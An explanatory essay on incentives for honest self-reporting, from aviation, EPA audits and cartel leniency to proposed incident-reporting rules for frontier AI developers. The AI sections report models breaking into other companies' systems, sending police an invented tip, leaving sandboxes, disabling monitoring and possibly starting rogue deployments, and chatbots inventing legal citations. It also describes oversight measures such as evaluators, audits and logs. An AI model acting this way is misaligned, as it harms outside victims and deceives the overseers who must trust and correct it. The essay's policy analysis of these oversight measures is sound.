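American aviation combines confidentiality with a waiver of penalties. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which found that people in aviation were not sharing information. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report dangerous situations, including their own mistakes. The reports go to NASA, the space agency, which cannot fine them or suspend their licences as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can.

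The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA protects the identity of people who send in reports. Each report has a strip that identifies the sender. NASA can use the strip to ask the sender questions, but then stamps it with the time and returns it to them without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and its rules prohibit it from using them for enforcement. The FAA says nobody has breached this confidentiality under NASA's management.

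The FAA may still learn about a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it on radar. It can then record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
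- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

People who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System get back a strip from the form, which proves that they filed a report. The system mainly covers mistakes and close calls, because NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

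Filing a report takes a pilot a few minutes and doesn't raise the chance of discovery, and the pilot can have a suspension waived if the FAA discovers the violation anyway. If avoiding a suspension is worth 100 to the pilot and the chance of discovery is 2%, the report is worth 2 on average, so spending a few minutes on it makes sense even when discovery is unlikely. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver.

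In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people who report themselves pay about as much as they would expect to lose by staying silent, whereas a pilot who qualifies for the waiver faces no penalty. Waiving the penalty weakens deterrence, but the waiver covers only inadvertent violations, which threats do less to prevent. It also offers little to habitual offenders. The FAA can still record a violation it doesn't punish, so a pilot who needs the waiver once probably can't get it again for five years.

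Boldmethod, a flight-training site, puts the total at more than 1.5 million reports since April 1976, an average of about 30,000 a year. But a large number of reports doesn't prove that flying has become safer, and a rise could mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, cite a 2004 finding by the US General Accounting Office that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme to measure how well the system worked.

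### Firms that would rather not look

Pilots often know when they have made a mistake, but a company may have to search for its violations. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) explains why a company may prefer not to look. Its main example is the brewer Coors, which paid for a costly review of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the problem. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about without the company's review.

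A self-audit, a firm's own search for problems, produces documents that a regulator can demand and gives employees knowledge they can testify about. Suppose that a violation causes $100 of harm, and that the regulator has a 30% chance of finding it if the firm has looked and 15% if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at about $333 so that a firm that has looked expects to pay $100, the full cost of the harm. A firm that hasn't looked then expects to pay only 0.15 × $333, or about $50.

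If the problem would cost 70 to fix, fixing it is worthwhile for society because it prevents 100 of harm. But the firm doesn't look for the problem, because it can expect to lose only 50 by staying ignorant, and looking and fixing would cost 70 plus the price of the audit. If the problem is too expensive to fix, looking is even worse for the firm, because it doubles the expected fine from 50 to 100.

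Pfaff and Sanchirico would therefore double the fine for firms that didn't look. At a fine of 667, a firm that hasn't looked also expects to lose 100, so it no longer gains by not looking. But regulators seldom know which firms looked, so they need some visible sign of it.

One such sign is how the regulator found the violation. Suppose that internal documents play a part in 70% of discoveries at firms that looked, and in 20% at firms that didn't. The regulator can charge 1⅓ times the harm when it had such a document and eight times the harm when it didn't. Both kinds of firm then expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article's text says one-third, but its equations require one and one-third.)

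Disclosure is another possible sign that a firm has looked for violations, because it has to look before it can report what it found. Suppose the regulator fines firms 100 for a violation they disclose and 667 for one it catches. If a firm finds a violation and has a 30% chance of being caught, it expects to lose about 200 by hiding it, so it discloses. This assumes that the report is accurate, but a firm might disclose minor violations so that the regulator doesn't search for serious ones.

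The regulator could also charge extra for any harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. This reverses the usual approach in criminal law, which punishes a firm more severely if it knew about a problem and did nothing. To set the charge, the regulator would need to know roughly what the repair would have cost.

Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that the fine is a firm's only cost from disclosure. Suppose instead that publicity costs the firm 40 whenever a violation comes out, and that this violation is too expensive to fix.

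| What the firm does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Looks and discloses | 100 + 40 = 140 |
| Looks and hides the violation | 0.3 × (667 + 40) = 212 |
| Doesn't look | 0.15 × (667 + 40) = 106 |

The firm would report any violation it found, so it avoids looking for them. To remove this incentive, the regulator would have to cut the fine for disclosed violations to about 66, or lower if it also wanted to cover the cost of the audit. A reduction large enough to make firms report known violations may therefore be too small to make them search for unknown ones.

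### The EPA's Audit Policy

Cases like that of Coors led several American states to protect firms that audited themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. One part of a fine takes back what the firm saved by breaking the rule, and the other, the gravity-based part, is punishment. The revised policy, EPA (2000), waives the whole gravity-based part for firms that meet nine conditions. It waives 75% if the firm meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or similar programme. The EPA also generally won't recommend criminal prosecution. The EPA (2021) still offered the full waiver on the same nine conditions.

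The firm must have found the violation voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law required. It must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovery, and before the EPA or someone else would probably have found it. It must then correct the problem, usually within 60 days, take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm or broke an existing order.

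EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, quotes the EPA as saying that nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020. The agency refused to reduce penalties because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. This may mean that it was lenient in applying the exclusion, or that firms with serious violations didn't come forward.

Early evidence suggests that most violations that firms disclosed were minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared violations disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those in the EPA's ordinary cases.

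| | Disclosed under the policy | Ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine | $5,674 | $17,800 (inside the agency); $527,236 (in court) |

The first column shows the fines the EPA proposed before any reduction, so it measures how serious the violations were. The telephone company GTE alone disclosed 600 violations, 511 of them for failing to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

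The way the EPA reduces fines may explain this pattern. A firm that reports itself must still pay the EPA what it saved by breaking the rules, so reporting saves it money only if the gravity-based share of the fine is larger than the chance of escaping detection. If the EPA would find one violation in five, that share has to be above 80%. For GTE it was about 98%, because the company had saved only $52,264 by not filing the notices. A factory that has put off buying pollution equipment may have saved much more. If those savings make up half its fine, reporting saves it money only if the chance of discovery is above 50%.

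The EPA can't easily give up its claim to the savings, since firms could then delay repairs, keep the money and report just in time. Pfaff and colleagues also suggest that some firms may disclose paperwork violations to distract inspectors from worse ones. If so, the policy could do harm, because the agency has to spend time on every disclosure.

The evidence on what firms do after disclosing is more favourable. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short studied compliance with the Clean Air Act and found that facilities that had disclosed violations later improved their compliance records. Regulators also inspected them less. A 2008 version of the paper found fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The effects were strong at facilities with clean past records, but there was no evidence of them at facilities with worse ones. The published version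 (2011) concludes that the firms deserved the lighter enforcement they received.

Firms chose whether to disclose, so this research doesn't prove that disclosure caused the improvement. A company that had just hired a better environmental manager might both report old violations and commit fewer new ones. The accident result is more convincing than the result for compliance records, because inspectors may record fewer violations when they visit a firm less often or have come to trust it.

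Firms also seem to disclose mainly when they fear discovery. Earlier research that Toffel and Short review found more disclosures from facilities that the EPA had recently inspected, prosecuted or singled out for closer attention. The policy therefore adds to inspections but can't replace them.

### Cartels and the race to confess

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Its members know what they have done, and each has evidence against the others. Under the American leniency programme, only the first member to confess avoids government fines, and its staff can avoid fines and prison. Since 1993, a firm has been able to qualify even after an investigation has begun, if the Department of Justice has not already learned of the cartel from another source.

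Suppose a cartel has two members. Each faces a fine of 100 if the cartel is found and expects another 30 in profit if it survives. The authority has a 10% chance of finding the cartel without help. Without leniency, a firm that confesses loses 130. If both firms stay silent, each has an expected loss of 0.1 × 130 = 13, so neither confesses.

With leniency, the first firm to confess loses only the 30 in profit. Silence costs 13 if the other firm also stays silent, but 130 if the other confesses. A firm that puts the chance of the other confessing at s expects silence to cost 13 + 117s, which is more than 30 once s is above about 15%. A fairly small suspicion is therefore enough to make a firm confess, if it can do so first. In laboratory experiments, leniency combined with a high fine deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them on its own, apparently because participants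 feared betrayal.

The effect on real cartels is harder to measure because nobody can count the ones that remain secret. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) therefore models how leniency should change the number of cartels discovered. If leniency exposes more cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters firms from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there would be fewer to find. Miller applied the model to all the government's cartel charges over a 20-year period, and the results were consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence.

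Other results are less encouraging. Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 programme made collusion harder, although the data did not cover the effects of an important reform in 2002. Data on more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013 show no significant link between the stronger amnesty and the break-up of cartels, though they show some association with fewer new ones. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) estimate that 80–90% of American leniency applications came after the government had opened an investigation. Many firms may therefore be reacting to the investigation as much as to their partners, and the authority saves less than if they had confessed earlier.

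### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Some lawyers have filed documents citing cases that a chatbot invented, and courts have had to decide how much credit to give for honesty about using AI. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal case in Wyoming, eight of the nine cases cited in one filing did not exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer who had drafted it admitted that he had used an AI tool and not checked the results. The legal team withdrew the filing and paid the other side's costs of responding to it. The judge gave them credit for this but still fined the drafter $3,000, removed him from the case, and fined two colleagues who had signed the filing $1,000 each.

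The lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) was less open. A federal appeals court found invented quotations and other serious errors in her brief and considered her explanations evasive and misleading. It fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility.

The lawyer who admitted using AI paid a larger fine than the one who was evasive, and was also removed from the case. The two fines are a poor measure of how much honesty helps, because different courts set them for different errors. The appeals court's statement is better evidence that candour would have helped, but the court didn't say by how much.

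Neither lawyer had come forward before the court noticed the problem. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a late admission deserves only a small reduction, because anyone can look up a citation and the court already has most of the evidence. A lawyer who finds an invented case in an old brief and reports it before anyone else notices should get a much larger reduction. But even a full waiver of a $3,000 fine may not be enough if the admission becomes public and the lawyer loses a client over it.

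### What works with only a few companies

Some of these methods work only when many people could have sent the same report. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by deleting the name, because thousands of other pilots could have made the same mistake. In an industry with five well-known companies, a description of an unusual accident may identify the company even without its name. NASA also receives enough reports to notice when many pilots misread the same chart, whereas five companies may produce too few to show a pattern.

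Other parts of the aviation system don't depend on how many people report. A regulator can have a separate body receive the reports and promise not to use them for punishment, even if everyone involved knows who sent them. It can also set a short deadline for reporting and exclude deliberate violations from this protection.

The leniency race requires at least two parties that share a secret. A company that hides its own accident has no partner firm that could report it, but its employees or contractors may know enough to do so. Promising leniency to the first employee or contractor who comes forward would give the company a reason to report before they do.

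With only five companies, the regulator could examine them all, so it saves little by not examining those that report themselves. It would also have few past cases for estimating the chance of discovery, so it would have to guess how much to reduce the fine for companies that report. Famous companies probably also suffer more from bad publicity, and reducing a small fine can't make up for that.

Close observation does make it easier to deal with firms that choose not to look for their own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico turned to indirect signs because a regulator can't follow how thousands of factories search. A regulator overseeing five companies could check directly whether, when and how thoroughly each had searched, and impose larger fines for violations at those that hadn't.

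## Designing honest reporting for frontier AI developers

Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to get frontier developers to report accidents honestly, and a few are already law.

### One developer's choice

Suppose a developer's model has broken into another company's systems and nobody outside the developer has noticed. The numbers here are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. Reporting the break-in publicly costs the developer 20 in lost business and trust (D). If the developer hides it and someone finds out, it pays a fine of 1 (P) and loses 50 in trust (T). The chance of discovery (q) is 0.2. Hiding the break-in costs 0.2 × (1 + 50) = 10.2 on average, about half as much as reporting it, so the developer hides it.

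| Change to the rules | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10.2 | Hide |
| Fine rises to 10 | 20 | 12 | Hide |
| Chance of discovery rises to 0.5 | 20 | 25.5 | Report |
| First report is confidential | 2 | 10.2 | Report |

Making the fine ten times as large would not change the developer's decision. The fine would have to exceed 50, and the state laws allow at most 1 for a first violation. Raising the chance of discovery above about 39% would be enough to make reporting cost less than hiding. Keeping the first report confidential would also be enough, because the developer would then bear only the staff time and the extra attention from officials. Even if there were a 20% chance of the report leaking, and a leak cost 20, reporting would cost 6 in total, which is still less than hiding.

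Now suppose nobody at the company has noticed the break-in either. Searching the records costs 1. If the company doesn't search, there is a 4% chance that outsiders discover the break-in and the company loses 50, which is an average loss of 2. (As in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a company that hasn't searched is harder to catch.) If the company searches, it pays 1 for the search and 2 for a confidential report, or 3 in total, so it does better not to search.

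A duty to search changes this if the expected sanction for ignoring it exceeds 1. A fine of 3 with a 50% chance of enforcement would be enough, because the expected sanction is 1.5. If reports were public, a company that found the break-in would hide it, and searching would cost 1 + 10.2 = 11.2. The expected sanction for not searching would then have to exceed 9.2. Confidentiality therefore makes companies more willing to search as well as to report.

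The example leaves out the main benefit of searching, which is that the company can fix a fault before it causes something worse. Anthropic searched its records in July 2026 even though no law clearly required it to. But a rule also has to work for companies that value this benefit less.

Existing and proposed rules change different parts of the calculation:

| Design | Main effect | Where it stands |
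|---|---|---|
| Triggers based on plain facts | More incidents fall under the duty | Proposal |
| Confidential reports, public summaries later | Lowers D | Law in California, and in New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| Safe harbour for prompt reports | Lowers the penalty for those who report | Used in aviation, environmental law and antitrust; only a suggestion for AI |
| Minimum testing and records | Makes it costly not to look | Mostly proposals |
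| Periodic reports | Makes silence conspicuous | Law in California for internal use; METR has run a pilot |
| Reporting duties on evaluators | Raises q | Proposal |
| Whistleblower protection | Raises q | Law in California, and in Illinois from 2027 |
| Independent audits | Raises q and prompts searches | Law in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Evaluators inside companies | Raises q and prompts searches | Voluntary at Anthropic since October 2026; proposed as law |

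Some of these designs are in use, but nobody seems to have measured whether any of them makes AI developers more honest.

### What should trigger a report

Under the state laws, reporting depends on whether a model deceived its developer and whether it materially increased catastrophic risk, which can take weeks to establish. Arnold and Llerena argue that deception or loss of control should be sufficient but not necessary to trigger a report. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or expose a security failure.

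A company would still have to judge what counts as unexpected. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask developers more factual questions. They ask how often a model left its sandbox, entered a system it wasn't authorized to access, obtained credentials nobody had issued to it, disabled monitoring or changed its own permissions. An engineer could usually answer these from the logs, without deciding what the model intended.

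Anthropic's own draft bill seems to keep the higher threshold. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the US Commerce Department. Under the draft, a court could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The news site TechCrunch objected that such risks are "a little bit far afield" from the hacking that worries the industry now.

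Bot Mutiny also reports a case that a plain-fact rule would cover. During a test, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The state laws probably didn't require a report, because the tip was far from catastrophic. A rule about unapproved contact with outside organisations would have required one, but only once Anthropic had noticed the tip.

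The drawback of a plain-fact rule is the number of reports it requires. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and overstep a limit in one of every 10,000, the company must report 100 events a day. Arnold and Llerena reply that a reporting duty can be broad if each report is short, and that lawmakers can require detailed reports only for a narrower group of incidents. They would also let an agency change the list of reportable events, so that companies could stop reporting a type of event once it was well understood.

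Companies could also reduce the count by giving their agents wider permissions, since an agent with access to everything cannot exceed its access. For systems outside the company, lawmakers could prevent this by asking whether the system's owner had given permission.

### Who reads the report, and when

California already keeps individual incident reports out of the public record and will publish only a yearly summary without company names. Arnold and Llerena would let a company that is still dealing with an incident send a simple notice first and a full account later. A report that stays in a state office with little authority burdens the company and helps almost nobody. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to pass reports on to officials who can act on them, and they criticise state laws that restrict sharing information about internal models.

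Secrecy also has a drawback, according to the same article. After the Hugging Face break-in, many of the most useful questions came from academics, independent critics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who could ask them only because the basic facts were public. An anonymous summary published a year later would not have given them enough information to do so.

One compromise is to publish a full account with the company's name once it has fixed the problem. In the example, a confidential report costs 2 and hiding costs 10.2, so the developer will report if it expects the later account to cost less than 8.2. The cost might be that low because old news about a solved problem attracts less attention. If the named account would still cost 20, the delay would not persuade the developer to report.

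A second compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recommend such tiered disclosure for risk assessments, and Charnock and colleagues recommend it for information about internal models. Tiered disclosure is more effective at protecting technical secrets than at preventing embarrassment.

### Safe harbours and the people harmed

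Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine and anonymise their reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem, which is close to a safe harbour. In the example, waiving the fine alone would not help, because the developer would save at most 1 and still lose 20 from publicity. A waiver matters more if the report could lead to larger penalties, for instance by revealing that the company broke its own safety framework several times.

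#### Whether it excuses carelessness

A safe harbour can make a developer more honest about break-ins but less careful to prevent them. Suppose a better sandbox costs the developer 1 and lowers the chance of a break-in by 20 percentage points. If the developer would hide a break-in, which costs it 10.2 on average, the sandbox saves it about 2 on average and is worth buying. If the developer can instead report in confidence at a cost of only 2, the sandbox saves 0.4 on average, which is less than it costs.

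The regulator could correct this by charging a reduced fine of 8 to companies that report. Reporting would then cost 10, still slightly less than hiding, and the sandbox would again be worth buying. This is Kaplow and Shavell's solution, but the regulator would have to know q and T to set the fine correctly, because at 9 the developer would hide the break-in.

A less precise but more practical approach is to attach conditions to the waiver, as the aviation and environmental programmes do. A company could lose the waiver if it had ignored earlier warnings, repeated the same failure or lacked basic safeguards. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under a condition about ignored warnings, OpenAI would have received a full waiver for reporting in early June but much less for reporting in late July.

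Conditions also make the protection less certain, and a company that doubts it will qualify may stay silent. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by promising confidentiality for every prompt report and applying the conditions only to the fine. In the example, the developer reports because of the confidentiality.

#### What injured third parties keep

A regulator has less right to waive a victim's claim than to waive its own fine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who writes that regulation should not weaken existing tort liability, the rules under which people can sue for harm. Amodei thinks AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability can't keep AI safe on its own.

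Keeping the victim's claim does make honesty more expensive. Suppose that the developer has to pay compensation whenever the break-in comes to light.

| Harm to the victim | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0.2 × (51 + 5) = 11.2 | Report |
| 20 | 2 + 20 = 22 | 0.2 × (51 + 20) = 14.2 | Hide |

The developer reports only if the harm is below about 10. A safe harbour that also covered compensation would remove this problem but leave the victim uncompensated. Lawmakers could instead triple the compensation for harm that a developer hid. Hiding harm of 20 would then cost 0.2 × (51 + 60) = 22.2, slightly more than reporting it, and the victim would still be compensated.

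A right to sue is of little use to people who don't know they were harmed. Several victims of the 2026 break-ins had noticed nothing until the developer told them. A safe harbour should require the company to tell victims promptly, even while the report is secret from everyone else. Victims would also need evidence. A law could keep the report itself out of court but still let them demand the logs and question the staff. Reporting would then neither help nor hurt their case.

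#### Whether it hides what the public should know

Some information about an incident is useful without the company's name. Other developers need to know about a faulty test setup, and software makers need to know which weakness a model exploited. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to pass such warnings to the public and vulnerable companies.

If one developer had five serious incidents in a year and its rivals had none, customers and voters would want to know its name when deciding whom to trust. A regulator could publish the number of incidents at each company, but this would punish the companies that search hardest, because those that never look would report zero. Also publishing how many records each company had searched would make the comparison fairer. A law could also end confidentiality after repeated or serious incidents, but companies would then have a stronger reason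 to hide any incident that would cause them to be named.

Confidentiality seems worth its drawbacks for a first incident that caused little harm, since without it the public might learn nothing. The case for it is much weaker if people are still in danger or the company has already had a chance to fix the same fault.

### Getting companies to look

A company that has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment has a reason to assess less if nobody sets a minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also lists risk assessment first among five principles for legislation, followed by testing and auditing.

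Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" assessment methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what those methods are. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but a general-purpose model in an open environment can fail in ways that nobody listed. If lawmakers wrote today's tests into a statute, companies might keep running them long after they stopped being informative.

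A duty to keep and search records avoids much of this difficulty. A law could require developers to keep logs of what their agents did, which outside systems the agents contacted and who approved the access, and to search those logs at fixed intervals. Anthropic was able to search its past test runs in July only because it still had the records. Record-keeping has to be compulsory, because a company that expects its logs to be used in court would otherwise have a reason to keep fewer.

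Compulsory testing by a government body would depend on whether that body had enough staff to keep up with developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that one proposed framework would require CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. However, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline.

#### Reports on fixed dates

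California already requires large developers to summarise the risks of their internal models, normally every three months. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that New York's law and the EU's code also call for reports on internal use, and offers a common format that would satisfy all three. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further, proposing that developers publish regular risk reports, with a published review by at least one independent evaluator.

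Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that fixed reporting dates save time and remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a release. Fixed dates have another advantage if the form asks directly whether any incident occurred, because a company that hides one must then make a false statement rather than stay silent. Answers to compulsory questions at scientific journals suggest that asking directly helps but doesn't make everyone honest.

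METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing to a test of periodic assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without any human knowing or permitting it. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to stop.

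The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact private information, and any of them could have left the pilot without the public finding out. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. A law that made participation compulsory would stop companies from withdrawing unnoticed and make the evaluator less dependent on their goodwill.

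### Evaluators and employees who report

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to report, within 72 hours of completing an assessment, any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. In 2026, one such evaluator, Irregular, seems to have left developers to decide whether to tell the public.

Such a duty can work even if evaluators miss most incidents. In the example, suppose an evaluator has a 25% chance of finding the break-in and reporting it, independently of anyone else. The chance of discovery rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. The expected loss from hiding is then 0.4 × 51 = 20.4, so the developer would report the break-in even if the report were public.

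The draft would achieve less than this, because evaluators would have to report a risk only if it was imminent and catastrophic. None of the 2026 break-ins would clearly have qualified. The draft would also let developers pay the evaluators, provided that the payment didn't depend on the results. TechCrunch questioned how this would prevent influence. Even an evaluator with a fixed fee knows it may lose next year's contract over a troublesome report. A public body that assigned evaluators and paid them from a levy on developers would remove that pressure.

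Employees often see problems before evaluators do. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR calls for much stronger whistleblower protections to assure the public that companies follow their own policies. California already protects some employees, and Morrison Foerster notes that the Illinois law creates confidential channels for staff who raise safety concerns. These duties begin in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

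If ten people know about an incident and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If better protection raises each person's chance to 5%, that combined chance rises to about 40%. In the example, this would be enough to make hiding the worse choice.

Legal protection for employees who speak out may not have much effect, since it can't stop colleagues from shunning them or guarantee them another job in a small industry. One senior employee spoke out only when he left. Bot Mutiny reports that David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

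Companies also reasonably worry that staff will reveal trade secrets or raise false alarms. Sending complaints to a regulator instead of the press addresses most of this concern. California protects employees who report either a violation of SB 53 or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, but someone who sees a smaller incident may be unsure whether it qualifies. Basing reporting requirements on plain facts would help here too, because employees could tell whether an event was reportable without estimating its effect on catastrophic risk.

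### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside party every year to check their compliance, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent rule. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.

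False reports are riskier for a company when an auditor can read its internal records. Annual audits also give the company a reason to search those records first. Anthropic, for example, discovered its fourth break-in while preparing material for METR.

A compliance audit mostly checks whether a company kept its promises, many of which it wrote itself. A developer that promises only "appropriate measures" in its framework could pass easily. The audit is more useful if the law also sets minimum standards for testing and records, because the auditor then has something definite to check.

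The companies also choose their auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might be able to assess them faster than a private assessment industry that doesn't exist yet. That would avoid the conflict of interest, though the government would have to compete with the companies for experts.

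### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, unlike an annual auditor, who sees it from time to time. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and in November Amodei made embedded evaluators one of the five principles for legislation.

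The argument for this access draws on the summer's break-ins. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's own monitoring or its response to worrying behaviour. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is hard to dispute, since an internal prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

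Anthropic put part of the plan into practice in October, when it began giving a METR team this kind of access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, while Anthropic kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

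Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties like that, Gyges writes, would probably have to step aside from an audit. A bank supervisor, by contrast, works for the government and can't be removed by the bank.

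METR's first results partly answer this criticism. Its staff compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

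The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed in how they described AI's effect on the company's research. The public version said that AI was speeding up the research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, so a ban on false statements would not have covered it, and somebody had to read both versions to find the difference.

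The same work shows the limits of voluntary access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say that important evidence was missing. Readers who trust METR learn something from this, but those who share Gyges's doubts can't check the conclusions.

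A law could deal with the problem of authority by making access compulsory, protecting evaluators from dismissal over their findings and letting a regulator see the redacted evidence. It couldn't easily supply more qualified people. It would also have to decide what evaluators must do when they discover an incident. If they report only to the company, they hardly change q. If they have to report everything to the state, employees may become more careful about what they say in front of evaluators. A duty to report only a short list of plain facts would leave evaluators free to discuss most other matters in confidence.

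### What Congress might change

No federal law requires any of this yet. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop the deployment of risky models, and senators have been negotiating their own bill, according to Bot Mutiny.

The House bill would override some state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure of risk, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei seems to take a different position in his November essay, where he says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The difference matters most in Illinois, where the state's audits might never begin if Congress overrode state rules on outside evaluation in 2027.
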